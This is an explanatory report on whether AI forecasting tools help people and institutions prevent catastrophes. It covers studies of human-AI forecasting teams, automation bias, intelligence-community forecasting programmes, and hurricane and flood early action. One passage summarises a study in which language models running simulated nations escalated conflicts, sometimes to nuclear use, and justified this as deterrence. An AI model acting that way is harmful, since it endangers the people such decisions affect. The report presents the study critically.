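*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a smaller study that used live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, put them in teams of three, and gave some teams one of four language models. Each person then entered their own forecast. Afterwards, she sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

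| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

Of the 42 people with AI, 33 were in groups that did worse than the models alone. The average score for all 42 was about 0.136, only slightly better than for people without AI. The people who used the model to check their own guesses did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to confirm what they already thought. The successful group asked what might intervene or what the market could be missing, and left questions about data to the model.

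This study can't establish that officials should argue with the system instead of asking it to approve their views, though that may be good advice. Ming did not assign people to a way of working, so the successful nine may have been better forecasters to begin with. They scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning tests. Since teammates worked together, nine people could be as few as three independent cases. The questions were also live on a public market, so anyone who copied the market price would have scored about as well as the best group. Ming also excluded one person for having a negative Brier score, which is impossible and suggests a mistake in the calculations. She calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

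### When a mixture beats either alone

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested whether human judgement adds anything to a model that is already better than people. In autumn 2025, people and AI models ranked 30 technology projects on the fundraising website Kickstarter by how much money each would raise. Each model read summaries of every pair of projects, in both orders, and picked the one that would raise more. A group of 346 managers divided the same 870 comparisons among them, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects. Nobody could look up the answers, because the fundraising had not finished.

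The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.74 with the final result, compared with 0.45 for the best investor and 0.19 for the managers. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, which was worse than Gemini's alone.

This was not inevitable. If two rankings have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome, and c with each other, an equal mixture of the two has a correlation with the outcome of roughly

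(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2c).

The more two forecasters agree, the larger c is and the less it helps to mix their forecasts. For Gemini's 0.74 and the investors' 0.45 to combine to 0.67, c must have been about 0.58, at the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues report between the investors and the leading models. If c had been below about 0.29, the mixture would have beaten Gemini.

Giving Gemini more weight would have avoided the loss, but the combined ranking would have been only slightly better than Gemini's alone. Under ideal weights, the investor's ranking should get positive weight only if its correlation with the outcome is higher than c times Gemini's correlation. That threshold was 0.43, and the investor's correlation was 0.45. Gemini's ranking already contained nearly all of what the investor knew about which projects would succeed.

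The study is still a draft and has several limits. The researchers merged finished rankings, so they did not test how investors do when they can question the model. They also chose the best model after the results were known. A fund would have to choose in advance, and the models ranked in a noticeably different order on a second set of projects. With only 30 projects, even the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

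The choice of measure also matters. The five projects that the managers ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's five. The managers were poor at ordering mediocre projects but good at spotting the few very large successes. Someone worried about catastrophe also cares most about a few extreme outcomes, so a person who adds noise on ordinary questions might still be worth consulting about extreme ones.

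In practice, users also don't know exactly how good the AI's advice is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when someone in this position can be sure of benefiting. They assume she knows how her own forecasts relate to the truth and can see how the AI's forecasts differ from hers, but is unsure how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. For forecasts scored by squared error, she can guarantee an improvement only if

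γ < δ × (the share of the variation in her forecasts that is noise).

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between her errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. (Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together.) If 40% of the variation in her forecasts is noise and δ is 0.5, then γ must be below 0.2.

When her errors and the AI's tend to go in opposite directions, γ is negative and the condition always holds, provided that the AI has some skill. She can then work out which part of the AI's forecast she could not have predicted from her own, and adjust her forecast slightly in that direction. When the two tend to make the same mistakes, the condition holds only if the AI is very good or she is rather bad, and in either case she is close to handing over the decision.

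Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models on real forecasting questions were positively correlated. This is a problem for advisory systems, which are meant to find what others have missed. Telling a model to concentrate on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

Advice can also make people less accurate if they don't realise it repeats what they already know, according to MIT research described in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*. For example, an analyst may already be more worried about a coup because of a newspaper report. If an AI system that read the same report warns her of a coup, she may take this as confirmation and become more worried still.

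Other experiments have found that people and AI systems together can do better than either alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises research in which Abels and Lenaerts formed groups of 2 to 16 people, models or both. The mixed groups did best, because the models were individually more accurate but the people were more varied. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people were much less accurate than an AI system at labelling a set of examples, but combining the two was more accurate than using the AI alone.

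In earlier research, teams of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* announced a reanalysis in October 2026 suggesting that this conclusion is too pessimistic, because people may use the AI badly at first but improve as they learn. A sales manager can learn this way because she finds out within weeks whether she was right to override the system, but an official who overrides a forecast of nuclear war will rarely get such feedback.

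### What people can still add

Some AI systems now roughly match superforecasters, so an ordinary person has more to gain from copying them, and less to add to their forecasts, than at the time of Schoenegger's trial. Schoenegger and colleagues foresaw this and compared it to chess. They said that for about ten years from 1994, a person working with a machine could affect who won, but after that machines were much stronger than people.

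Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues for combining superforecasters with AI. By the reasoning above, whether the combination helps depends less on how good the superforecasters are than on whether they make different mistakes from the AI. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, now asks how much human supervision the systems need at all. In half an hour, an AI system can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But it cannot read some web pages, and it sometimes misapplies probability or misses a connection that other forecasters would make.

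A person can correct some faults in an AI system's forecast without offering her own probability. For example, if she notices that the system could not open an electoral commission's website, she can supply the figures from the site and have the system forecast again. This gives the system information it lacked, whereas averaging its forecast with her hunch may only add noise.

Using human expertise to design AI systems has also had mixed results. Dhawka and colleagues interviewed 15 prize winners from a recent contest for forecasting bots. Many had tried to build their own forecasting techniques into their bots, and often found that these made little difference. One of the most successful said that whenever he tried something fancy, it did worse than "just letting the base model do its thing".

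### Tools that raise questions

Since 2025, developers have built many advisory systems of the kind the 2021 agenda proposed, but they have measured far less about these systems than about forecasters.

One simple tool, a browser extension from a 2025 hackathon, reads the news page a user is visiting, writes forecasting questions about it and offers to post one on a prediction site. It might ask someone reading about a border clash whether either country will recall its ambassador within a month. Another, from the same event, helps with decisions such as where to open an office. The user describes the choice, and a language model suggests options, the factors that matter and a weight for each factor. The model then scores every option on every factor, and the tool adds up the totals with ordinary arithmetic in a table that the user can correct. Neither tool came with a test of whether it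 helped people ask better questions or make better choices.

Another approach is to write scenarios. One builder whom Dhawka and colleagues interviewed had six models each imagine a low, a middle and a high version of the future, then split each version into low, middle and high variants. The bot combined the resulting 54 predictions. The builder based the method on past work as a professional forecaster, but the bot was among the less competitive in the sample. Scenarios might still help a person to think, even if they don't make a bot more accurate.

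A forecasting bot can also find details that a busy person would overlook. One bot had to predict how many cities a web page would list by a certain date. It counted 29 dots on a picture of the page and saw that the text was last updated in 2022. It then found that the page's author had changed jobs at about the time the updates stopped, and concluded that nobody was likely to add another city. It gave 29 a 90% probability. An adviser that searched this thoroughly could be very useful, though this is a single success, chosen by the bot's builder.

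Two experiments have measured what happens when a tool gives people something other than an answer. In a side study, Ming gave 30 people a small model that she had retrained to withhold answers and ask about their reasoning instead. Thirty percent of them reasoned back and forth with the model, compared with 21% in the main study. But those who would otherwise have copied the model's answer could not, and they scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. Users rated the model between 1 and 2 out of 10. Officials under pressure would probably stop using a tool they disliked this much, even if it was good for them.

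*Human-AI Complementarity* tested several kinds of assistant for people who were labelling examples. Only one made them significantly more accurate than having no assistant. It carried out a search and showed them the evidence, and people using it were right 73.3% of the time. Search alone made no difference. It makes sense that people would judge better when they can inspect the evidence, but this result could be due to chance. The study compared nine conditions with the unassisted one, and if none of them had any effect, there would still be about a one in five chance that at least one would produce a result this strong.

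### Why questions are hard to score

Anyone can score a probability once they know whether the event happened. A suggested question can't be scored this way because it has no outcome of its own. Its value depends on what the person asking would do with each possible answer.

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100. An official thinks the chance of the loss is 5%, so she does nothing and expects to lose 5. An adviser suggests asking whether a rival has cancelled its soldiers' leave. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it has, in which case the danger rises to 20% and she should take the precaution. Otherwise the danger falls to 1.25% and she should do nothing. Her expected loss if she asks is

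0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 3.

The question is therefore worth 2 to her. Another question might be equally likely to move her estimate to 8% or to 2%. Even if it were just as interesting, it would be worth nothing to her, because she would do nothing in either case.

To score the adviser, an evaluator would need to know all these probabilities, costs and options, and whether the official would have thought of the question anyway. The evaluator also sees only one of the possible answers. If the soldiers' leave turns out not to have been cancelled, the question will look like a waste of time, even though it was a good one to ask.

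Researchers often ask experts to rate the advice instead, but Ming notes that fluent AI-assisted writing can sway these raters regardless of its substance. Builders of forecasting bots have tried another way to define good questions. Some told Dhawka and colleagues that the questions in a fast-moving tournament resolve too quickly or depend too much on chance, and praised an effort by the company Mantic to collect questions that best separate good forecasters from bad ones. Such questions help test forecasters, but they may not matter to anyone's decision.

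A better test might be to give people a realistic case file containing a danger that is easy to miss, and see whether those with the AI tool find it more often. An evaluator would know the right answer in advance, and could also check whether the tool distracted people with dangers that weren't there. However, the case can only include dangers its writer has thought of, so the test wouldn't measure an adviser's most valuable ability, which is finding dangers nobody had thought of.

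Accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure, even when measuring it is easy. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of a bakery that used AI to forecast the next day's sales. The forecasts became more accurate and the bakery threw less away, but it also sold less.

### Relying too much, and too little

The 2021 agenda warned that people might rely too much on a forecasting tool. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is good reason to doubt it.

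*AI Help Nearly Halved Their Ability to Catch Its Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute asked 416 people to check an AI's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions, some with an AI assistant and some without. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, and 61.7% or 64.5% with it, depending on the assistant. But people with an assistant did better when the AI they were checking was right and much worse when it was wrong, catching only 20.6% of its mistakes, compared with 36.7% for people working alone.

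Suppose a system produces 1,000 forecasts and 50 contain a serious mistake. At those rates, someone checking them alone would catch about 18 of the mistakes, and someone with an assistant would catch about 10. The assistant would not be worth using if the mistakes include a missed warning of war, even when overall accuracy stays the same. However, checking answers is not quite the same as taking advice on a forecast, and the participants were not responsible for the consequences.

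*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested how advice from a person or an AI system affected the way 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The participants were members of the public who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so the study doesn't show what training would do. But the results suggest that a short introduction to AI could leave officials more likely to rely on it too much than no introduction would.

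People can also rely on AI too little. Swedroe, in *AI Meets DIY*, summarises a 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman of 3,141 conversations between private investors and an AI investment adviser. The more the investors intervened, the worse the recommended portfolios performed, with each extra message associated with a 2.1% fall in the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. Within a conversation, the last portfolio the AI suggested usually did worse than the first. The investors had pushed the recommendations towards shares that had recently risen and towards fewer companies.

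The same study bears on the agenda's other warning, that careless presentation might encourage leaders to take risks. When the AI's tone went from neutral to positive, the odds that an investor would buy were 43% higher. Investors also tended to buy the riskier portfolios, not the safer ones. Nobody assigned the tone at random, so the AI may have sounded more positive when an investor was already keen. The result is still a reason to test a forecast's wording as well as its accuracy. A president told of a 95% chance of avoiding war may act differently from one told of a 5% chance of war.

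Remedies for over-reliance on AI advice conflict with remedies for under-reliance. Warning people not to trust the system may lead them to override good advice, while urging them to trust it will make them miss more of its mistakes. They need to know when it tends to be wrong, but there have been too few crises between nuclear powers to find out when it would be wrong in one.

### Simulated crises

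A leader who relies heavily on an AI adviser is in particular danger if its advice tends towards escalation. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested language models for this tendency in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They simulated eight fictional nations, each run by a copy of the same model. On every turn, the models chose from a list of actions ranging from peaceful negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis.

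All five of the tested models escalated at least some of the time, in ways that were hard to predict. The models often got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some justified their actions as necessary to deter an enemy or strike first.

This is a good reason not to let such models make military decisions on their own. It is much weaker evidence about officials who receive advice, because the simulation included no people. An official can reject a recommendation, ask for alternatives or telephone the other side. The study also had no comparison group of people playing the same game, so it can't show whether they would have escalated less. The models were all available by 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

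The simulation also does not test whether a forecast could make a risky action look acceptable, a danger raised in the 2021 agenda. An adviser could have this effect without recommending force.

A more relevant experiment would put officials in a crisis exercise, randomly assign half of them an AI adviser and the other half ordinary staff, and compare their decisions. If the AI adviser raised the share choosing military action from a third to a half, researchers would need about 130 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could recruit that many mid-ranking officers and diplomats, but not that many heads of government. An exercise also couldn't reproduce the fear and exhaustion of a real crisis, which might make leaders rely too heavily on the system's advice or ignore it.

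## Whether institutions act on forecasts, and what happens when they do

Even when an official weighs advice sensibly, their organisation's budgets, hierarchy and habits can stop a good forecast from making any difference. US intelligence agencies spent ten years collecting forecasts that their analysts hardly ever used. Hurricane and flood forecasts have a much better record, partly because people had planned their responses in advance.

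### Ten years of forecasts that analysts ignored

The tournament that produced the first superforecasters was one of two forecasting projects that the US intelligence agencies funded between 2010 and 2020. The other was a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded in points because real money might have created conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts there. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports, and that the tournament's methods were more accurate still. (Lifland says a later review debunked a popular version of this claim, that superforecasters without access to secrets beat the agencies' own experts.)

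One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market over its lifetime, or about one citation for every 10,000 to 20,000 forecasts. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training course, but nobody Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put tournament-style forecasts into a finished report. Some analysts may have read the forecasts and changed their minds without citing them, though nobody has shown that this happened often.

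The market also had no permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council took it over for a while, then handed it back to IARPA, the research agency that had helped create it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

### Officials' explanations

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who knew these projects, in jobs ranging from regional analyst to national security adviser. They asked how a new forecasting programme could become permanent and sorted the answers by the obstacle each one implied. Fifteen people mentioned bureaucratic politics, fourteen said decision-makers were not interested in probabilities, and twelve said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only two thought the platforms were too hard to use, and two blamed distrust of the methods.

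One political problem was that no one was in charge of the forecasting. As one official put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." Some analysts also had reasons to avoid the forecasts. A prediction market gives a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's, which threatens people who have built careers on their expertise. It also leaves a record of who was wrong, which vague phrases such as "a real possibility" do not.

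Several officials thought the forecasts answered the wrong questions. One said the platforms focused on things that could be measured and made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful." Another argued that most important foreign policy decisions do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Under the cost-loss rule, that difference matters only if the threshold for acting lies between the two figures. A forecasting team has to talk to the person who will decide to learn the threshold, and neither project had a regular way of doing that.

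Officials also wanted to know the reasoning behind forecasts. The low count for distrust of the methods understates this, because Samotin and colleagues classified one such complaint as lack of interest. That official said people struggled to interpret a probability without knowing the logic behind it, which neither project summarised systematically. When the researchers asked what should accompany a forecast in an intelligence report, most people wanted an explanation of how it was made, and others wanted to know who had made it.

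These were the opinions of people who already knew the platforms, and a typical analyst might have given different answers. One of the few who had not valued the forecasts said he had assumed the forecasters were bored and had no real job. The ranking of the top three obstacles also means little, since it depends on three people out of 25. The interviews are better evidence that the main obstacles were organisational, which more accurate forecasts would not have removed.

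Many interviewees thought a senior champion could overcome the politics. If an undersecretary asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing, analysts would have a reason to supply it. One official said a few stories of forecasts that changed decisions would do more to win analysts over than any rigorous study of accuracy.

### Later programmes in the United States and Britain

A public successor, Foretell, began at Georgetown University. In 2022 it became INFER, run by a University of Maryland laboratory and the company Cultivate Labs with seed money from Open Philanthropy. According to RAND, the research organisation that later took it over, INFER was meant to expand to classified government sites. RAND renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024 and wanted it to become the world's leading crowd forecasting programme on US government policy. RAND (2024) described that year's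 progress as groundwork for combining the crowd's views with expert analysis.

The programme has since closed. Its archive, which RAND keeps online, records 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people on 409 questions. Forecasters also wrote 183,752 explanations, so this time the forecasts came with reasons, but an official would still have needed someone to summarise thousands of comments in a page. The archive doesn't include a reason for the closure. Programmes end for many reasons, including budget changes, so the closure doesn't show that the forecasts were useless. But there appears to be no public account of the forecasts changing a government decision.

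The British government created its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, to make its intelligence analysis more rigorous. INFER (2023) announced that the two programmes would forecast the same science and technology questions and compare the results. Cosmic Bazaar then had about 2,000 forecasters. Unlike the American market, it had an owner inside government, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. This makes it a useful test of whether having such an owner leads institutions to act on forecasts, but no evaluation of its effect on decisions appears to be public.

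The Federation of American Scientists' 2024 policy memo *Collaborative Intelligence* attributes much of the earlier failure to internal politics. It proposes a simple way for policymakers to request forecasts, and a regular review of how forecasts had influenced decisions. A request process would help avoid forecasts on the wrong questions, because the decision-maker would choose the questions. The review would provide the evidence that sceptics of forecasting grants have asked for. RAND's work on the problem continues with *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), which considers how forecasting could fit the way intelligence analysts already work.

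### The Forecasting Research Institute's influence

Rosenberg says the institute's forecasts have already informed important decisions. Outsiders can check only parts of this.

| Claimed influence | What the public can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' scaling policies | The institute has published research on biological risks and safeguards | Which companies changed what |
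| Advice to senior US national security officials | Nothing specific | Who they were and what they decided |
| A funder's call for better AI benchmarks | The call cites the institute's 2022 tournament | Whether the funder would have issued it anyway |
| Research for governments | The International AI Safety Report and other policy reports cite the institute | Whether any reader acted on it |

The call for benchmarks is the best-documented case. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also showed that results on those benchmarks would not settle their disagreements about how AI would affect the world. Both findings suggested researchers needed harder and more informative tests. Rosenberg says that the funder, Coefficient Giving, told the institute that the tournament had played a role in the call.

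The forecasters had underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, but their advice still held because faster progress made new tests even more necessary. The institute also had unusually easy access to this decision-maker, which had funded its work and could issue a call for proposals at once. Government officials rarely have such a direct route from forecast to action. A better benchmark reduces harm only if someone later uses it to make a safer choice.

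The claim about scaling policies would matter more if confirmed, since it concerns companies' actual safeguards. One reader of Rosenberg's defence raised a different doubt, that the companies might ignore their policies when profits were at stake and would probably have behaved the same without the institute. An outsider could judge this from drafts of a policy written before and after the advice, plus a record of the company following the final version when doing so was expensive, but no such record is public.

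Rosenberg also reports that national security officials became interested when ForecastBench results suggested that AI would soon catch up with the best human forecasters. Their interest suggests that the results reached people with power, but it isn't evidence that any of them used an AI forecast.

### AI forecasters in government

There is very little documentation of governments using automated forecasters. The forecasting company Mantic "has also worked for the British government," according to the Hürriyet Daily News, which doesn't identify the department, the questions or the results. No official contract or evaluation appears to be public. The same article reports that Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for new regulation in its industry.

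Financial firms have moved faster. A co-founder of Preseen told the newspaper that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers, and some Mantic customers already use its forecasts when trading. A trader who gets a more accurate probability than the market's knows what to do with it, has the money ready and profits from being right. An official who learns that the chance of a coup abroad has risen from 20% to 40% may have none of these advantages.

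AI systems could remove some of the obstacles the intelligence officials described, by letting an analyst choose the question and see the reasoning. But an AI forecaster would still need an office to run it. It might also make internal politics worse, because being outperformed by a program threatens senior analysts' standing even more than being outperformed by a crowd of colleagues, and the record of who was wrong is just as clear.

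### Better hurricane forecasts

Weather agencies face fewer of these problems, so their forecasts show how valuable accuracy is when people do act. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) compares forecast and actual wind and rain in each county for all 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States between 2005 and 2022.

A study of hurricane forecasts found that they changed federal spending on protection. When forecasters expected hurricane-force winds in a county, the federal government gave it $36 million more for protection than it gave counties where they expected weaker winds. Before Hurricane Irma, for example, Miami-Dade County received over $13 million, which helped pay for more than 9,500 hours of police overtime for evacuations and other preparations.

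Molina and Rudik then used forecasters' mistakes to estimate whether those decisions reduced harm. Suppose two similar counties get winds of 45 metres per second, but forecasters had predicted 45 for one and 35 for the other. A forecast can't change the wind, so if the second county suffers more damage, the likely reason is that it prepared less. They estimate that predicting winds 10 metres per second too low adds about $220 million to a county's damage, or more than $5,500 per person, and $20 million to federal spending on its recovery.

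One way to value better forecasts is to assume that costs rise with the square of the error. Cutting a typical error from 6 metres per second to 5 then removes 11 units of squared error (36 − 25), while cutting it from 2 to 1 removes only 3. The same 1 metre per second improvement is therefore worth more when forecasts are poor. This method includes both the cost of unnecessary precautions and the damage when needed precautions are not taken, and it does not require knowing what each household did.

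A government programme to improve hurricane forecasts began in 2007. NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts*, which summarises a study by Molina and Rudik, shows that typical errors in forecast wind speed fell from 13 to 20 miles per hour before 2007 to 9 to 13 from 2013. Molina and Rudik calculate that improvements since 2007 cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. That saving per storm is more than the federal government spent on all weather forecasting in 2015.

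The exact figure is uncertain. An early version by Molina and Rudik put the saving since 2009 at 5%, and a later one put the saving since 2007 at 23%. The study also lacks data on storm surges, the seawater that hurricanes push ashore. If storms that forecasters underestimate also tend to bring worse surges than their winds would suggest, the study will attribute to forecast errors some damage that better preparation could not have prevented. Still, even the 5% version found benefits more than ten times the cost of running and improving the forecast system.

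### Cash before a flood

In July 2020, the World Food Programme used a forecast to decide when to help poor families along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The United Nations had settled in advance which forecast would start the operation, what agencies would do, and which fund would pay.

The operation had two triggers. On 4 July, forecasts gave a more than 50% chance that the river would spend three days in a row above a level it reaches about once in five years. Staff then began telephoning families on existing aid lists to confirm their details. On 11 July, a shorter-range forecast put the water at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level, which released the money. Most families got it between 14 and 16 July, before the forecast peak on the 17th. The programme sent 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks of food.

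The World Food Programme's *Acting Before a Flood to Protect the Most Vulnerable* (2021) describes the 2020 payment as the fastest in the fund's history. In 2019, cash from the fund arrived 100 days after the flood peaked.

Aid agencies did not choose who would receive the cash at random, because they were unwilling to withhold emergency help from some families for an experiment. But the programme paid only through the mobile payment company bKash, so people without a working bKash account missed out. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, compared 6,803 households that were sent the money with 2,235 that were on the same lists but had no working account. They telephoned the households 10 to 12 weeks later and, in a second survey, asked a smaller group about hunger during the flood.

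| | Without cash | With cash |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything to prepare | 53% | 59% |
| Moved family members to safety | 30% | 33% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Bought food before the peak | 38% | 42% |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

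Families that received cash also lost slightly fewer animals, belongings and crops. They were no more likely to be earning a wage afterwards, and adults' diets had not clearly improved three months later.

The largest effect, on hunger during the flood, relies on what people remembered five months later. The families with working accounts were slightly better educated, and may have been better organised in ways the survey did not measure. Pople and colleagues repeated the analysis using only people with no schooling. The effects on welfare were similar, but those on preparation and losses were no longer statistically significant. The effect on life satisfaction is harder to interpret, because people who received no money may have felt worse after seeing their neighbours receive it.

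Most importantly for forecasting, the study compares early cash with no cash, not with the same cash after the flood, so some of the benefit would have come from the money whenever it arrived. The forecast's contribution is clearest in the preparations, because families can't use money that arrives after a flood to move cattle before it. In a 2024 draft, Pople and colleagues found that each day of earlier payment improved adults' diets further, but this analysis was exploratory. The draft also reports that after five months, families who received no cash had caught up with those who did on children's meals and life satisfaction.

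Only 60% of families who did not receive cash said they had received a warning, so good forecasts were not reaching many of the people in danger. The payment may itself have served as a warning, so Pople and colleagues can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of knowing that a flood was coming.

### Which conditions carry over to catastrophes

Hurricanes and floods happen often enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes and for officials to learn when to trust the forecasts. People also know how to respond, such as by leaving, moving animals to high ground or buying food. Governments and aid agencies had set aside money and, in Bangladesh, had agreed on the exact forecast that would release it. False alarms would also have wasted fairly little money. If the Jamuna had not flooded, the World Food Programme would still have given very poor families two weeks of food.

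Pandemics share some of these conditions. Severe ones are rare, but smaller outbreaks are frequent enough to test forecasts of how fast a disease will spread. Known useful precautions include testing, protective equipment and early payment for vaccines. A government could therefore copy much of the Bangladesh scheme by deciding now which outbreak forecast would trigger vaccine funding.

Forecasts of AI accidents are harder to act on. Forecasters may learn little from small incidents about a system that escapes human control, and experts disagree about which safeguards would stop such a system. Delaying a powerful AI system is also expensive, so a company that did so after two false alarms might ignore a third warning that was correct.

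Nuclear crises have the fewest of these advantages. There have been too few to test forecasts against, and the best response depends on how a rival will interpret it. If a government raises its military alert whenever the forecast chance of war passes 10%, the rival may see the alert and prepare for war, so a false alarm could start one.

Catastrophes are too rare to practise on, but governments can make someone responsible for the forecasts, set aside money and agree in advance on what will trigger action.

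### Designing a trigger

The choice of what to forecast matters because acting on a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a health ministry will pay for vaccines if forecasters put this year's chance of a severe epidemic above 5%. The chance is 8% without the vaccines and 2% with them. Any forecast above 5% leads the ministry to pay for the vaccines, which lowers the chance to 2%. Any other forecast leaves the chance at 8%, so no forecast they give can be right.

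The ministry could instead ask for the chance of an epidemic if it does nothing. The correct answer is 8%, which leads it to buy the vaccines. But once it has bought them, nobody can score that forecast.

Bangladesh avoided this problem because the trigger was the height of the river, which cash payments could not affect. A pandemic trigger could similarly depend on how many countries a virus will reach within a month, if one country's vaccine purchases would not change that number much. For AI, the trigger could depend on whether a system will pass a test of some dangerous skill. Such events are also likely enough for forecasters to build a track record.

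Two triggers would be safer than one, as they were in Bangladesh. The first could be a forecast, such as an even chance that AI will match expert virologists at laboratory work within a year. AI companies could then start building protections, and governments could draft rules for screening DNA orders, which would cost little compared with delaying a product. The expensive safeguards would start only at the second trigger, when a system matched the experts on a test. The second trigger matters because forecasters can expect a milestone too late, as most did for this one in the institute's biorisk study. The safeguards would still start if the forecast failed, though with less time to prepare.

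A company might try to avoid a costly trigger by choosing optimistic forecasters or an easier test. This would be harder if an independent body chose the forecasters and the test in advance. The rule would also need legal force, or money that someone else controls, because a company that wrote its own rule could otherwise change it.

Automatic action is a bad idea when a mistake could start a war. At a 2026 conference that Harvard Kennedy School reported on, the security expert Juliette Kayyem said she wanted predictive tools to take her "up to the point of decision," with a person responsible for what happened next. A trigger can leave the decision to people by requiring a meeting instead of an action. For example, if the forecast chance of war passed 10%, senior officials would have to meet within a day and consider steps that would be safe even if the forecast were wrong, such as calling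 the rival or postponing a military exercise. If they took none, they would have to explain why in writing.

Samotin and colleagues asked intelligence officials about a milder version of this rule, which would require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement with it. Sixty percent of those interviewed supported the requirement. Some thought it would stop superiors from so easily picking only the analysis they liked. Opponents expected analysts to treat it as a formality, or to resent it so much that they would resist using forecasts at all.

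## Whether grants for these tools favour safety

A forecasting tool can work well and still be a poor use of charitable money. A company might have built it anyway, traders and rival states might get it before anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe does, or it might help developers make dangerous AI sooner. Supporters of these grants hope for differential progress, in which protective abilities advance faster than dangerous ones, but whether that happens depends on what the grants fund.

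### What funders asked for

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered about $8–10 million for "AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning". The funder expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $1 million, for projects lasting six months to two years.

For forecasting, the funder wanted AI that makes judgmental forecasts more accurate or more relevant. A forecast is relevant if it helps someone decide what to do. When a candidate's chance of winning an election goes from 45% to 60%, most people have no reason to act differently. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful to a legislator voting on the tax. The relevance criterion addresses the "so what?" complaint a reader made about forecasts in 2024. The funder also wanted tools that break a vague question into measurable ones, explain a forecast, or build an explicit model of how several quantities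 affect one another.

On sound reasoning, it called for tests of whether AI models are truthful, consistent and aware of their own limits, and for tools such as fact-checkers and programs that trace a claim to its origin. One suggestion was a program that reads a debate and proposes bets the two sides could make.

Coefficient Giving judged proposals by their chance of success and their potential effect on high-stakes decisions. It cared most about catastrophes involving AI or biology, but expected only a minority of projects to address these directly, because it thought methods that improve decisions in one field would often work in others. The other projects would therefore reduce catastrophic risk only if their methods carried over. The evidence that they would is weak, since accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk in the 2022 tournament.

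The call for proposals was open until 6 February 2026, according to Open Philanthropy's forum notice, *Request for Proposals*. On 25 February the funder said it was winding down its forecasting fund and would probably support fewer projects than it had announced. No list of grants from the call appears to be public. The fund closed on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It gave no reason for the closure in either statement, so the closure is not evidence that it decided forecasting doesn't work. Abramovitch, who wants such grants to end, was glad to see the fund close but doubted that Coefficient Giving would spend less than $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 or 2027.

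Other funders have offered smaller sums. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* covered automated research and automated forecasting, including systems that track risks continuously and keep a record of their sources. Foresight Institute says one of its grants paid for an open-source forecasting bot at Metaculus. The coordination section of its later *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* instead invites tools that help groups deliberate and make decisions.

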